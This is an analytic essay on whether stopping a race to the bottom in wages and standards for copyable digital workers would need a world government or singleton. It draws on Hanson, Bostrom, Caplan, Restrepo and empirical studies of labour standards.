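# Would Preventing a Race to the Bottom in Digital Labour Require a World Government?

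## Digital labour, singletons and the question at issue

Digital labour is work by software that can replace a human worker. Economists and philosophers began writing about it long before such software existed, because software can be copied in a way that people can't. Anyone with a working copy and enough computers can run an identical one for little more than the cost of the machines. If competition among such workers pushed their pay, and perhaps their quality of life, down to the bare minimum, the result might be one that hardly anyone wanted and that no country could avoid alone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in a 2004 essay, *The Future of Human Evolution*, that only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, could stop such competition. Other writers hope that tariffs, sanctions, treaties or strong defences would be enough, and some doubt that the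 outcome needs preventing.

Most of the argument is theoretical, because no country has yet had a workforce made up mainly of software. Claims about such a workforce come from economic models and comparisons with earlier episodes of competition.

### Workers that copy like files

It takes about a quarter of a century to raise and train a human contract lawyer. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) asked what would change if one such lawyer existed as software. Her copies could take on cases as soon as they were switched on, so their number could grow as fast as factories could make the hardware. Hanson allowed for some friction, because jobs differ, labour markets need time to absorb newcomers, and near-identical minds might do badly in trades where originality matters. But raising and training each worker, the slowest step in supplying skilled labour, would no longer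 be necessary. The remaining limits would be economic and political, and would depend on who would pay for copies and who would try to stop them.

A digital mind is any mind that runs as software, and there are two quite different ways to make one. Hanson had in mind an emulation, which he later shortened to "em", made from a particular human brain. Researchers would first need a good model of how each of the brain's small parts (synapses, cells or clusters of cells) changes state in response to its neighbours. They would then take a real brain apart, record every part's state and connections, and run the whole model on a computer. They would not need to understand how the brain as a whole produces thought. Hanson compared the procedure to porting an old program to a new machine without rewriting it. The emulation should behave much as the original person would, for example when drafting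 a contract.

An AI system has no such original. Engineers build it, today mostly by training a large network on human writing and other data, and its skills and aims come from that training. Hanson's 1994 scenario was that emulations might arrive first because intelligence would prove so hard to design. No one has yet emulated a human brain, but companies already sell AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, to customers who would otherwise pay people to do programming, clerical work or customer support.

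Nobody knows whether these agents experience anything. Their behaviour cannot tell us, because a system trained on what people write about their feelings will talk fluently about feelings whether or not it has any. There would be less doubt about emulations, but some would remain. Hanson conceded that some people would deny that an emulation felt anything, but it would have to act just as if it did, and he expected many people to believe what it said about its feelings. The term "digital labour" covers both agents and emulations, whether or not they experience anything.

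### Three races under one name

A race to the bottom is a process in which competitors each lower pay or standards because the others do, and end up with an outcome few of them wanted. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi calls the more general phenomenon an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Farmers got more food from a given piece of land than foragers did, so their numbers grew and they tended to win fights over territory. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming themselves, even though early farmers were worse fed and more diseased than foragers. Assadi offers this only as a plausible reading of the evidence.

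Assadi's test, in Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, is what people would have chosen beforehand. Those who live at the end of the process may well approve of it, because things tend to work better when the participants like them that way. A race could therefore have taken place even if the resulting workforce of copies were contented. The word "bottom" implies that the outcome is bad, which Assadi's definition does not, so anyone who uses the word needs a separate argument for that.

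Writers on digital labour often run three such races together.

The race in human wages is the most familiar. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* explains it with a simple production model in which adding workers lowers the wage if technology and capital stay fixed. The model doesn't require emulations. In Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, human wages rise at first, while computers mostly make people more productive, and may fall later, once computers do most of the jobs. Falling wages don't necessarily mean falling welfare, though. Hanson forecast that humans would lose the ability to earn wages, and the economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2016), took this to mean a very comfortable future in which humans would be to robots roughly what shareholders are to a company's staff. But this would be true only for people who own shares. Hanson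 was more careful in his 1994 essay, where humans grow richer if they hold a broad spread of assets. He warned that many might not bother and would later want politicians to fix the mistake.

Digital minds would also race against each other. Each copy has a running cost, which is the hourly cost of its hardware, energy and upkeep. Hanson told Gizmodo that an em's wage must fall to roughly that cost, plus a share of training costs and whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job. A wage that covers only the running cost is a subsistence wage. Today's AI agents receive no wage, and the vendor pays for the hardware and keeps the remaining revenue. Treatment of digital minds could worsen along with their pay, because rest, leisure and protection from deletion would raise an employer's costs. If the software has no experiences, none of this hurts anybody and the "wage"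 is merely a price. If it does, the number of minds affected could be enormous. Hanson imagined billions of emulations living and working in a single high-rise building, given enough power and cooling.

In the regulatory race, governments compete with each other. If one state limits the number of digital workers or how they can be used or treated, and a neighbouring state does not, firms may move their work across the border. The first state may then loosen its rules to win them back.

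A remedy for one of these races can leave the others unchanged. Hanson suggested that politicians under pressure should tax emulations and their copies and give the proceeds to the people who lose out, which he thought better than a ban. Suppose a copy of a digital lawyer costs $1 an hour to run, and competition has brought its pay down to $1. The government adds a tax of 50 cents an hour and gives the money to human lawyers who have lost their work, so they recover some of their income. The copy still earns only $1, because another copy will accept the job at that rate. The client now pays $1.50 and has a new reason to send the work to a country without the tax, which increases the pressure on governments to loosen their rules. Hanson acknowledged part of the problem in a footnote, where he noted that if each copy counts as a person, his tax takes from the poor and pays the relatively rich.

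### Singletons and world governments

The proposal to end such competition from above requires defining two terms that are easy to confuse. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Its powers include preventing any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and exerting effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. Control over its domain would let the agency set a floor under pay for digital labour, or a cap on copies, everywhere at once. Its ability to prevent threats would keep the floor in place, since no rival could grow strong enough to challenge the agency by ignoring it.

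The definition specifies what the agency can do but leaves its form open. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a friendly superintelligent machine that nothing else could thwart. A singleton could contain many kinds of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal state does. It could even be a moral code rather than an organisation. Bostrom describes a code that tells its followers to give preferential treatment to other followers. For example, firms that paid their digital workers more than the running cost could give better terms to other firms that did the same. Once enough firms took part and could detect cheats, the holdouts would gain by joining, and the code might spread to everybody without a government or army to enforce it. Bostrom would count the code as a singleton if it was detailed enough to coordinate behaviour across world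 society.

World government is a narrower idea. In *Politics as a Vocation*, the sociologist Max Weber (1919) defined a state as a human community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. Others may use force only as far as the state permits. Weber insisted that a state can be defined only by this characteristic means, not by its aims. Assadi extends the definition to the whole world, so that a world government is a body with a monopoly on legitimate force over all of human civilisation, including any parts of space that people control. The definition leaves open how such a body would treat its subjects and what its stance on digital labour would be.

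No existing institution comes close to meeting this test. As Assadi says, global bodies generally cannot use force against a state that defies them. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for instance, works largely by offering help with civilian nuclear power and withholding it from countries that it finds to be building weapons in violation of the non-proliferation treaty. Such arrangements are usually called "global governance", and the writer Robert Wright argued on the Lawfare podcast that they are preferable to world government. The line between the two is blurry. Assadi says he cannot tell whether the United States was one state or several between 1781 and 1789, when it was a loose confederation, and a worldwide confederation would raise the same doubt.

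As the moral code shows, a singleton need not be a world government. A world government could also fall short of being a singleton. Bostrom points out that a government of the Earth would not be one if independent space colonies were within its reach, and a world government too weak to put down a rebellion could not protect its own supremacy.

Bostrom's concept of a singleton is broad, which makes it easy to misapply. He says that all singletons can solve global coordination problems, but it doesn't follow that every arrangement that can solve them is a singleton. If it did, the claim "only a singleton can stop the race" would be true by definition and would not tell us whether the world needs a government. The claim has content only if a singleton must have the two powers. A treaty on digital labour among sovereign states that otherwise set their own taxes, arm themselves and threaten each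 other as they please is not a singleton, even if the treaty works perfectly.

A world government also would not raise anyone's pay merely by existing. It would end the regulatory race because it would have no other government to compete with, but if it allowed digital workers to be copied freely, their pay and human wages would keep falling. Assadi similarly says that a world government makes it possible to avoid an evolutionary future but does not ensure it.

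### Four questions in one

Whether preventing a race to the bottom would require a world government depends on the answers to four narrower questions:

1. Does the race occur?
2. Can one permissive state spoil everyone else's limits?
3. Can anything short of a singleton stop that?
4. Is the cure worse than the disease?

The case for a single world authority holds only if the answer to the first two questions is yes and the answer to the rest is no.

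Some of the three races might occur without the others. For example, human wages could fall while digital minds, if they have experiences at all, enjoy their work. The evidence on whether the races would occur comes mainly from models, which predict low pay if copying is cheap and competition is free. The dispute is over whether those assumptions would hold.

Hanson wrote in 1994 that without a world government or strong multilateral agreements, some country would eventually develop uploads, and a ban elsewhere would only have delayed the transition. This does not establish that other countries would have to adopt that country's rules. Whether they would depends largely on how much a restrictive state loses by keeping its own.

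Hanson's phrase includes one alternative to world government, agreement among states. Assadi adds another, a strong defensive advantage, which would make territory and property much easier to hold than to seize, so that a community could ignore what its rivals do. He thinks that either could in principle stop competitive pressure, and finds it hard to see how an evolutionary future could be avoided without one of them or a world government. On his account, world government is one of three possible routes, and anyone who says that the other two are unavailable has to show why.

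Whether a world government would be worse than the race to the bottom is the hardest of the four questions to answer. Bostrom is broadly sympathetic to a good type of singleton, but grants that when a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. How much of that risk is worth taking depends on how bad the bottom would be, and for the digital workers themselves, that depends on whether they can be badly off at all.

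## How copying lowers wages and changes the workers

Ordinary hiring decisions would drive down pay for digital workers. A firm adds another copy of a digital lawyer as long as the copy brings in more from clients than it costs to run, and the firm's competitors do the same. The copies undercut each other to win clients, so the price of an hour of legal work falls. Firms stop adding copies only when that price has fallen to the cost of running a copy for that hour.

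### The wage formula

For a copy that runs all year, the running cost is

w = rK + e

where K is the price of the hardware, r is the yearly cost of owning it as a share of that price, and e is the yearly energy bill. The rate r covers both the machine's loss of value and the return that its owner could have earned elsewhere. Suppose that hardware for one digital lawyer costs $10,000, that r is 30% (25% for loss of value and 5% for the return), and that the machine draws 200 watts at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour. Owning the hardware costs $3,000 a year, and 1,752 kilowatt-hours of electricity cost about $175. The total is about $3,175, or $0.36 for each of the year's 8,760 hours.

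These numbers are invented for illustration. Of the lawyer's $3,175, $3,000 goes to whoever owns or financed the machine and the other $175 goes to the power company, so the lawyer can keep running but has nothing left over.

Hanson's own rule, in io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, adds training costs and a margin for competition. Training matters little once there are many copies. If it costs $1 million to turn an em into a good tax lawyer, each of 100,000 copies has to recover only $10. Competition matters much more, because the owner of the only suitable mind could charge far more than $0.36 an hour. The wage falls close to that level only if rival suppliers exist and do not collude. In his 1994 essay, Hanson thought some families of copies might decide centrally how many of themselves to make, to control prices.

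Some emulations must also be willing to be copied. Hanson's contract lawyer agrees to a copy if she thinks its life would be worth living on its wages and starting wealth. She might agree even if the copy began life in debt for its own brain and body, as long as it could expect to repay the loan. Most emulations might refuse such terms, but the few who accepted would keep making copies until pay fell to the lowest level that any of them would take. A large fraction of all contract lawyers would then be copies of one person. AI agents do not have to be willing, since the vendor decides how many to run.

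Hanson states these conditions in *The Age of Em* (2016), in a passage that Caplan quotes on Econlib. He assumes that enough ems will copy themselves to fill new jobs and that they have not organised to avoid competing. Wages then fall to near the full cost of the hardware, and most premiums for talent disappear, because a brilliant em is as easy to copy as a mediocre one. Employers who now economise on lawyers because of the expense would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors.

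By the same formula, rest raises the cost of each working hour. An em who works eight hours a day and rests for the other sixteen on the same hardware still costs $3,175 a year but works only 2,920 hours, so each working hour costs about $1.09. Hanson told io9 that a copy that works for eight hours and then ends would cost only a third as much in hardware per hour worked. He expected most em workers to be short-lived copies of this kind.

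### While hardware is scarce

Wages can't fall this far until factories have built enough machines. If clients would pay $20 an hour for the digital lawyer but there is only enough hardware for a thousand copies, the price stays near $20, and the $19.64 above the running cost goes to whoever controls whatever is scarce. If several vendors have equally good lawyers and compete for machines, they will bid a machine's rent up to about $175,000 a year, although it cost $10,000 to make. If machines are plentiful but only one vendor has a good lawyer, that vendor keeps the difference. An em who owned herself and had no rivals could keep it too.

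Rents of that size give manufacturers a strong reason to make more machines, and each new batch lowers the price clients pay. How fast the price falls depends on how quickly companies can build chip plants, power stations and data centres, and on whether they can borrow the money.

Emulations could face a severe shortage of computing power. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^15 and 10^18 operations per second, and puts the peak capacity of all the world's computers at about 10^21, based on a 2023 estimate. That would be enough to run between a thousand and a million brains. AI agents do not reproduce a brain and may need much less computing for a given job, so these figures are a poor guide to how many agents could run.

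### The ceiling on human pay

People who sell the same service as a copy cannot charge much more than the copy costs. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, describe the cost of doing a job by machine as a ceiling on what humans can earn from it. They call labour "economically redundant" once that cost falls below the cost of keeping a person alive. Someone who needs $10 a day for food and shelter and works ten hours has to earn $1 an hour, and cannot compete with a machine that does an hour of the same work for $0.36. At first, people move to jobs that machines do badly, as they have for centuries. The ceiling lowers everyone's wages only when machines can do nearly everything.

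Korinek and Juelfs wrote in August 2022, using GPT-3 as their example of advanced language software, and judged AI to be nowhere near able to do all human work. Their description of the technology is now out of date, but the ceiling argument doesn't depend on it, because it concerns what happens once a machine can do a job, whenever that happens.

Restrepo, a Yale economist who also advises the AI company Anthropic, starts from the point where machines can do everything. He assumes that computers will eventually be able to do every kind of work with some finite amount of computing, and that the total amount of computing grows without limit. He then separates "bottleneck" work, such as producing food and energy, from "supplementary" work, such as hospitality or crafts. The economy cannot keep growing unless bottleneck work expands (or becomes infinitely valuable), while supplementary work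 can stay at a fixed quantity without holding growth back. Computers end up doing all kinds of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. A person whose work computers can also do then earns

W = A × CEU

where CEU ("compute-equivalent units") is the computing needed to reproduce the person's work, and A is the output that one more unit of computing would yield. If replacing a plumber for an hour would tie up computing that could otherwise have produced $40 worth of goods, the plumber earns $40. In supplementary jobs that nobody has automated, people earn less than the cost of replacing them, since otherwise automation would pay.

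Restrepo concludes that human wages would on average be higher than before, even though labour's share of total income would fall towards zero. He and Hanson both expect pay to settle at the cost of running the substitute. Their forecasts look opposite because they disagree about how high that cost would be.

The invented example held r at 30%, which would be far too low in a fast-growing economy. Hanson suggested to io9 that an em economy could double every month. An investor who can double her money in a month elsewhere will not rent out a $10,000 machine for less than about $10,000 a month, or nearly $14 an hour. The copy would still be at subsistence, because all of that would go to the machine's owner, but a human competitor could live on $14 an hour. Human wages could fall below subsistence in such a boom only if hardware became far cheaper, which is the case io9 describes.

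Long-run wages also depend on whether anything besides computing runs short. In Restrepo's model, computing (which can stand for computing and energy combined) grows for ever and its marginal value settles at a constant. The Epoch AI article predicts that land and energy will become the limiting factors, since investment cannot expand them. Its author thinks technological progress could hold human wages up for a time but finds it highly plausible that they will eventually fall below subsistence. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026) note in *Discussion* that Restrepo's predictions are about a world in which computing is abundant. These are long-run predictions, and wages could move quite differently in the meantime.

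The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that machines will ever replace people wholesale. In a talk quoted in *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, he predicts that smart machines will always complement somebody's work, though whose work they complement will change. A doctor might become more of a friend, persuader and motivational coach. People who are good at working with machines would become very rich and employ others as what he calls personal servants. Cowen appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything.

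Restrepo accepts that trade would continue but denies that it would protect wages. If one trading partner is large enough, it produces both goods itself, and its costs set the price at which the smaller partner can sell. Cowen's coaches and servants could have work and might be paid well, but they could not earn more than it would cost to replace them with software. Korinek and Juelfs allow for "nostalgic jobs", in which customers want a human because she is human. No copy can substitute for her, so this limit on pay doesn't apply. That would help only humans, because a digital coach would still have to compete with its own copies.

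Parts of this account can be checked against labour statistics. Korinek and Juelfs cite research by David Autor showing that real wages have stagnated or fallen in recent decades for large groups of less-educated American workers. They also cite a study by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that attributes most of the declines to automation. So technology can lower a large group's pay while the economy grows. But the machines in these studies took over particular tasks, and nobody could copy an entire worker.

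Employment in the jobs most exposed to AI is more directly relevant, but it is easy to overinterpret. Firms also cut hiring because of high interest rates or weak demand, and people shut out of one occupation can often find another. Even a clear fall in employment would show only that software was replacing people, not that wages were heading for the running cost. The price of digital labour is a better test of that. If the mechanism works as Hanson describes, competing vendors' charges for an hour of software work should fall towards the cost of the hardware and energy behind it.

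### Income guarantees when copying is free

A government could let wages fall and guarantee everybody an income instead. This might be affordable for humans. Korinek and Juelfs argue that machines capable of making labour redundant would produce so much that sharing the output should in principle be easy. But a government could not afford to guarantee an income to minds that can copy themselves at will.

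Suppose that output doubles every month, which would be extremely fast, and that the number of copies doubles every week. After 13 weeks, output is eight times as large, but the population is 8,192 times as large, so income per head is about a thousandth of what it was. A government that began by guaranteeing $50,000 a head could now afford about $49. In practice the hardware would run out first and most of the new copies would never start, but the guarantee would still have failed. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, reaches the same conclusion about any minimum income for minds that may copy themselves without limit. He adds that settling space wouldn't help, because even at the speed of light the resources within reach would grow only as a power of time, while unrestrained copying is exponential.

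The economist Thomas Malthus made this argument about humans in 1798, but living standards have risen over the last two centuries. Bostrom's explanation is that human population growth has been limited because most people do not want as many children as they could support, and those who do still need many years to raise them. The Hutterites, a religious community opposed to birth control, have averaged about nine children per woman. Even their children take about 15 years to mature, whereas a copy is an adult from the start. Reluctance to reproduce might not last among digital minds either, since those that liked being copied would soon outnumber those that did not.

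One reply is that parents should pay for the new minds they create. *Superintelligence 17* summarises Bostrom's later book as saying that the population explodes when new minds draw on a common pool, and that funding them from their parents' wealth can avoid this. In the invented example, $63,500 invested at 5% yields the $3,175 a year that one copy needs. A parent with $635,000 could make nine copies and provide for all ten minds, but a tenth copy would leave at least one mind with less than $3,175 a year.

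The arithmetic of this reply is sound, but the endowment would protect copies' incomes and not their wages. Copies with private means can afford to work for less than their running cost, and some might. The rule would also need enforcing, because firms that want cheap labour have good reason to skip the endowment. Hanson told io9 that the further a minimum wage rose above the market level, the more eagerly businesses would evade it with hidden copies, and that stopping them might take draconian enforcement. Firms could evade an endowment rule the same way, so it would also need licences or taxes on copying, and inspectors who can find the copies.

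### What competition selects for

As pay falls, the kinds of minds in the workforce change. Hanson acknowledged in 1994 that few people who would make productive emulations would work for subsistence wages today. But those who refuse make no copies, so their share of the population shrinks. The most common values would soon be those of the few original people who were willing to work for the least. Lenders would speed up this change by seeking out candidates with unusually hardy or pliable values, who would be the most likely to repay. Hanson also mentioned, without advocating it, that someone could use drugs or torture to alter an emulation's values, repeating the experiment from an identical starting point until it worked.

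Hanson did not expect copies to become as poor as possible, because a badly deprived mind does poor work and a lineage spreads by earning enough to buy more copies. Selection therefore favours whatever brings the best financial return in the long run, and leisure survives only if it earns back what it costs. Attitudes to death would also change, and some copies might regard being shut down as no worse than being too drunk to remember a party. These copies would accept risky ventures that others refused, and Hanson expected their outlook to prevail.

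Caplan thinks this reasoning undermines much of Hanson's later book, which forecasts em life by analogy with ordinary human behaviour. He asks on Econlib why employers who can copy anybody wouldn't mostly copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. His objection is compatible with the selection argument and suggests that selection would go further than Hanson allowed. The change would be even faster with AI agents, because developers can train them for the traits that customers want.

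Bostrom's 2004 essay describes two places where selection of this kind might lead.

In Bostrom's scenario "The Mindless Outsourcers", engineers learn to separate an emulated mind into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. An emulation might then stop doing its own arithmetic and buy time on a specialist module instead. Later it might hire a language module, and finally an executive module that inspects its goals and runs its affairs. Emulations that preferred to do these things themselves would lose ground to more efficient rivals. The eventual result might be what Bostrom calls an uninhabited society, with complex, highly productive systems and great wealth but no conscious beings to benefit from it.

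For this to happen, minds must be divisible into usable modules, the modules must work together well enough to outperform whole minds, and the resulting systems must lack experience. Any of these conditions could fail. Bostrom says modules might need so much tailoring to one another that the most efficient unit would still be about the size of a human mind. He sees no compelling reason to be confident of this, but he offers no evidence against it.

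His second scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", assumes only that the activities people value for their own sake, such as friendship, music, games and love, stop contributing to success. It doesn't require modules or the loss of consciousness. Humans evolved to enjoy these activities in conditions where doing so helped them survive and reproduce. In an economy of copies, the fittest worker might be one who does nothing but repetitive drudgery, perhaps to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

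One might object that display is useful. A peacock's extravagant tail shows its fitness because only a fit bird can support one, and much human art and humour may work in a similar way. Bostrom replies that much display in nature serves sexual selection, which copying eliminates, and that an auditor who can inspect a mind directly would give a more reliable signal using fewer resources. Signals that consume resources are also not always worth having, as when rival chiefs compete by destroying their own wealth in public. The reply about auditors is weaker than it seems, because men could already court women with an accountant's certificate of their wealth and fitness but don't, as a participant in the *Superintelligence 17* discussion pointed out. Still, the objection would establish only that some kind of display survives, and that kind might be tedious.

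Bostrom presents both scenarios only as possibilities. He sees no strong reason to accept or reject the assumption that competition would lead to them by default, and he wants to weaken confidence that evolution tends towards things we value. Both scenarios are conjectures built on the selection argument, which is more secure because it requires only that minds differ in their willingness to be copied and that copies inherit the difference.

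### Rich owners and other exceptions

Subsistence wages for machines need not make humans poor. In 2011 Caplan reported on Econlib that he and Hanson almost completely agreed on this. Wages would fall to subsistence for humans and robots alike, but humans would also own land, capital and vast numbers of robots, while the robots would have to live on their wages. His slogan was "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after the economist Julian Simon, who argued that growing populations make people richer. On Restrepo's figures, people's share of income would depend heavily on what they owned. Eight billion human brains perform about 10^28 operations per second at the highest estimate, and he cites 10^54 as a possible long-run total for computers. On his model, people with nothing to sell but their labour would receive a vanishingly small share of world income, even if their wages were higher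 than today's.

The owners would also have to hold on to their property. Hanson expects them to, because ems would depend on the same legal and financial institutions, and robbing one group would make everyone else's property less safe. Caplan answers that fast ems would live through millennia in a single human year. If each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, and about a hundred generations passed each year, the risk would be around 40% a year. Caplan himself is not worried, because he expects employers to select ems for docility, which would also make them easier to exploit.

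Those who value leisure and friendship could survive and keep everything they own, yet still shrink to a tiny fraction of the population as efficient competitors took over unclaimed resources. Bostrom would call this a disaster because of what people could otherwise have done with those resources.

In *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, the computer engineer Wei Dai listed six ways average living standards might stay well above subsistence. Two of them, strong defences and population control by a world government or superpower, resemble routes that Assadi lists, and the other four require neither.

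Wei Dai argued that a nation with too many minds and too few machines for them to work with would lose power to better-balanced rivals, and so would have a selfish reason to limit its population. Hanson replied, without elaborating, that Dai should learn more growth theory. Dai's argument is harder to apply to digital minds than to humans, because factories could produce workers and tools together. Some ideas might also lead minds to spend effort spreading them instead of reproducing, as arguably happens in rich countries now, but minds that resisted such ideas would multiply faster. Wars and disasters might occasionally reduce numbers, but a population with backups could recover as soon as it had new hardware.

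The remaining possibility is growth without limit, which Caplan defended on Econlib (2009). He argued that economics is about value rather than matter, and asked why everybody couldn't preside over a simulated utopia. Cowen replied in the comments that this supported Hanson's argument, since virtual people would be the easiest thing to produce. The owner of a spare machine can use it to run better scenery for an existing mind or to run another worker, but only the worker earns enough to cover the cost of running it.

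In the discussion of Wei Dai's list, Hanson also pointed out that his forecast was mostly about the median income, while Wei Dai cared more about the average. In Caplan's future, a few billion wealthy humans could raise the average far above subsistence while nearly all minds lived at subsistence level. Whether that counts as avoiding the bottom depends on whose lives we count and what those lives are like.

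### Whether subsistence is bad

Hanson thinks life at subsistence could be good. In passages of *The Age of Em* that Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson writes that a poor em need not suffer hunger, sickness or physical pain. Poverty would also carry less stigma where almost everyone was poor. He told io9 that spectacular virtual surroundings would cost little compared with running an em's brain. Retirement could also be cheap, because the cost of running an em is proportional to its speed. At a thousandth of normal speed, the lawyer in the example would cost a little over $3 a year.

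He also reminds readers that almost all humans lived near subsistence until a few hundred years ago. Caplan finds no comfort in this, because an American parent whose child was destined for a subsistence wage would hardly feel better on hearing that most animals had lived the same way. The historical comparison also fits poorly with the surveys in Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017), which show that people living in poverty do not share the romantic view of it. But human poverty usually involves the hunger and illness that Hanson says ems would escape, so these surveys don't refute his claim that the copies would be comfortable.

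A more serious concern is that employers might not provide the comfort. Hanson argues that pain must be a poor motivator for skilled work, since modern employers hardly ever use it. Caplan replies that they avoid it because their workers would quit. Where workers could not quit, as in the labour camps of Stalin's Soviet Union and Nazi Germany, the authorities used pain freely, and even Stalin's nuclear scientists worked in fear of execution. Hanson also argues that slavery is barely profitable when free workers already earn subsistence wages. If so, there is one less motive for owning ems, but an em whose owner controls the hardware is still unprotected. Hanson himself warned that thieves might copy an em and torture the copies into working. How well ems live at a given wage would therefore depend heavily on whether they can leave, which depends on law and enforcement.

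If the copies said they approved, that would be weak evidence that the process was good, because minds that disapproved would have left few copies to ask. Hanson can fairly say that their approval would still count for something, because it is their life.

Caplan and Bostrom judge a workforce without conscious experience very differently. Caplan wrote in 2011 that mindless robots would no more consume wages than his toaster eats bread, and that humanity could then look forward to an extremely bright future. Bostrom considers his uninhabited society a catastrophe, though it might contain much the same machines. Their judgments differ because Caplan assumes humans still own the machines and enjoy what they produce, while Bostrom imagines that competition has left nobody who can enjoy it.

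## How one permissive state can undo other states' limits

A government that disliked these prospects could pass a law limiting a digital worker to eight hours of work a day and guaranteeing it the use of its hardware for the other sixteen. Using the earlier invented figures, an hour of a digital lawyer's work would then cost about $1.09 in that state and $0.36 in a neighbouring state without the law.

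The permissive neighbour can put pressure on the rule in four ways. It can sell legal work abroad more cheaply. It can offer investors a better return on their machines. Its economy can grow faster, which in time pays for a larger army. Finally, a government that expects any of this may drop its rule before it happens. Cheap exports and mobile capital need open borders, but faster growth and the fear of falling behind can have much of their effect even when borders are closed.

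Bostrom argues more generally that a state may control which minds prosper inside its borders, but states without such rules will outperform it unless its rules also happen to maximise output. Only limits that carry a net cost are therefore at risk. If rest earned back the extra 73 cents an hour, firms would allow it without a rule.

### Cheap exports and mobile capital

Clients in other countries will hire the cheaper lawyers. The restrictive state can keep foreign legal work out of its own market but not out of third countries, where its firms will lose business. A state that exports little digital work has little to lose, and if it lets the cheap work in, its own clients save money, so the country as a whole might even gain. The pressure for repeal comes from the firms that lose business and can easily name the rule they want removed. If the rule was meant to spare digital minds from working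 without rest, importing the work also defeats that purpose, because the lawyers across the border still get no rest.

Capital is harder for a restrictive state to keep. Suppose hardware is still scarce enough for an hour of legal work to sell for $1 everywhere. In the permissive state, the owner of a $10,000 machine can sell 8,760 hours a year. After $175 for electricity and $2,500 for depreciation, the owner makes about $6,085, a return of 61%. In the restrictive state, the owner of the same machine can sell only 2,920 hours and makes about $245, or 2.4%. Investors will put their next machine in the permissive state, much as companies already book profits where taxes are low.

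A restrictive government could forbid its own citizens to invest abroad, but it could not stop foreigners from investing in a permissive state. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the researcher expects construction to go ahead wherever governments permit it. New York and San Francisco restrict building so tightly that housing costs several times what it costs to build, while China and Dubai build whole cities very quickly. He expects more such building as the payoff rises.

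### What happened to human labour standards

Governments have faced both of these pressures over human workers, and researchers have tried to measure how they responded.

*A race to the bottom in labor standards?* (Davies and Vadlamannati, 2013) followed 135 countries over 17 years and found that when labour standards fell elsewhere, a country tended to lower its own. The earlier working paper, *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?* (2011), estimates the size of the effect for 148 developing countries from 1985 to 2002. It scores each country on an index of 37 kinds of violation of collective rights, such as the right to strike, and compares that score with the average for all the other countries, giving larger economies more weight. If every other country's score fell by one point, a country's own score fell by about 0.41 points. A typical fall elsewhere (one standard deviation) went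 with a fall of 3.8% at home.

The effect was clearer in enforcement than in written law, which suggests that governments kept their laws but stopped looking for violations. It was also strongest where standards were already weak. Among countries in the lower half, a typical fall in standards was associated with a 5.1% decline, whereas in the upper half only enforcement declined, by 0.8%.

These results are sensitive to how the study controls for worldwide trends, which could lower standards everywhere at once and look like a race. Researchers often guard against this by comparing each country only with the average for the same year. When Davies and Vadlamannati did so, the result reversed, and a one-point fall elsewhere went with a rise of more than five points in the country's own score. They argue that the method is unsuitable here because a country with high standards automatically has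 a lower average among its neighbours. This is plausible, since no government behaves as that estimate implies. But the finding still depends on how well a simple time trend separates competition from everything else that changed in those years.

Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022), in *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*, thought that earlier studies had measured competition too loosely. They treated countries as rivals to the extent that their exports were similar, and gave more weight to larger exporters. They also looked only at cases in which rivals' protections had worsened, because a race to the top would produce the same correlation as a race to the bottom. The estimated effect was 0.004 (standard error 0.025) in a sample of 137 countries from 1985 to 2002, and −0.025 (standard error 0.060) in a sample of 144 countries from 1994 to 2010. Neither estimate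 differs detectably from zero. The only hint of a race to the bottom came from a variant with very broad product categories, which can count exporters of wooden goods and exporters of steel as rivals.

These results are compatible. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi tested competition for export markets and said that their finding might not extend to competition for investment, the kind Davies and Vadlamannati had in mind. Governments may relax enforcement to attract factories but not in response to cheaper exports. If so, competition for investment would be the stronger pressure, though a country's size is only a rough guide to how much it competes for investment.

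Theory doesn't settle the matter either. In *Global Value Chains and Labor Standards*, Im and McLaren model governments that set standards while companies choose where to produce. Opening up to the world makes each country richer, and richer countries want stricter standards, so all of them end up with stricter standards than they would have had in isolation. But when further countries join the world economy, a country's standards can rise or fall, depending on whom it competes with. In an earlier version, Im and McLaren (2021) noted that their model was arguably biased towards finding a race to the bottom, but they still found no general reason to expect one.

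Strict rules sometimes spread. The political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect" in 1995, after the state's limits on vehicle emissions. Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash (2009) describe the case in *Trade-based Diffusion of Labor Rights*. Carmakers elsewhere met California's limits so they could sell cars there, and often found it cheaper to build all their cars the same way. German manufacturers, who sent half their American exports to California, had adapted by the 1980s. Having paid for the change, they lobbied for equally strict rules in Germany and the rest of the European Community, so that their competitors would have to pay too. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* reports evidence consistent with the same pattern in developing countries that export cars and parts to stricter markets.

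Greenhill and colleagues looked for a California effect in the labour rights of 90 developing countries between 1986 and 2002. Those that exported to countries with strong legal protections for labour rights tended to have stricter labour laws themselves. The link with actual workplace practices was weaker. Together with Davies and Vadlamannati's results, this suggests that open trade may improve labour laws while competition for investment weakens their enforcement.

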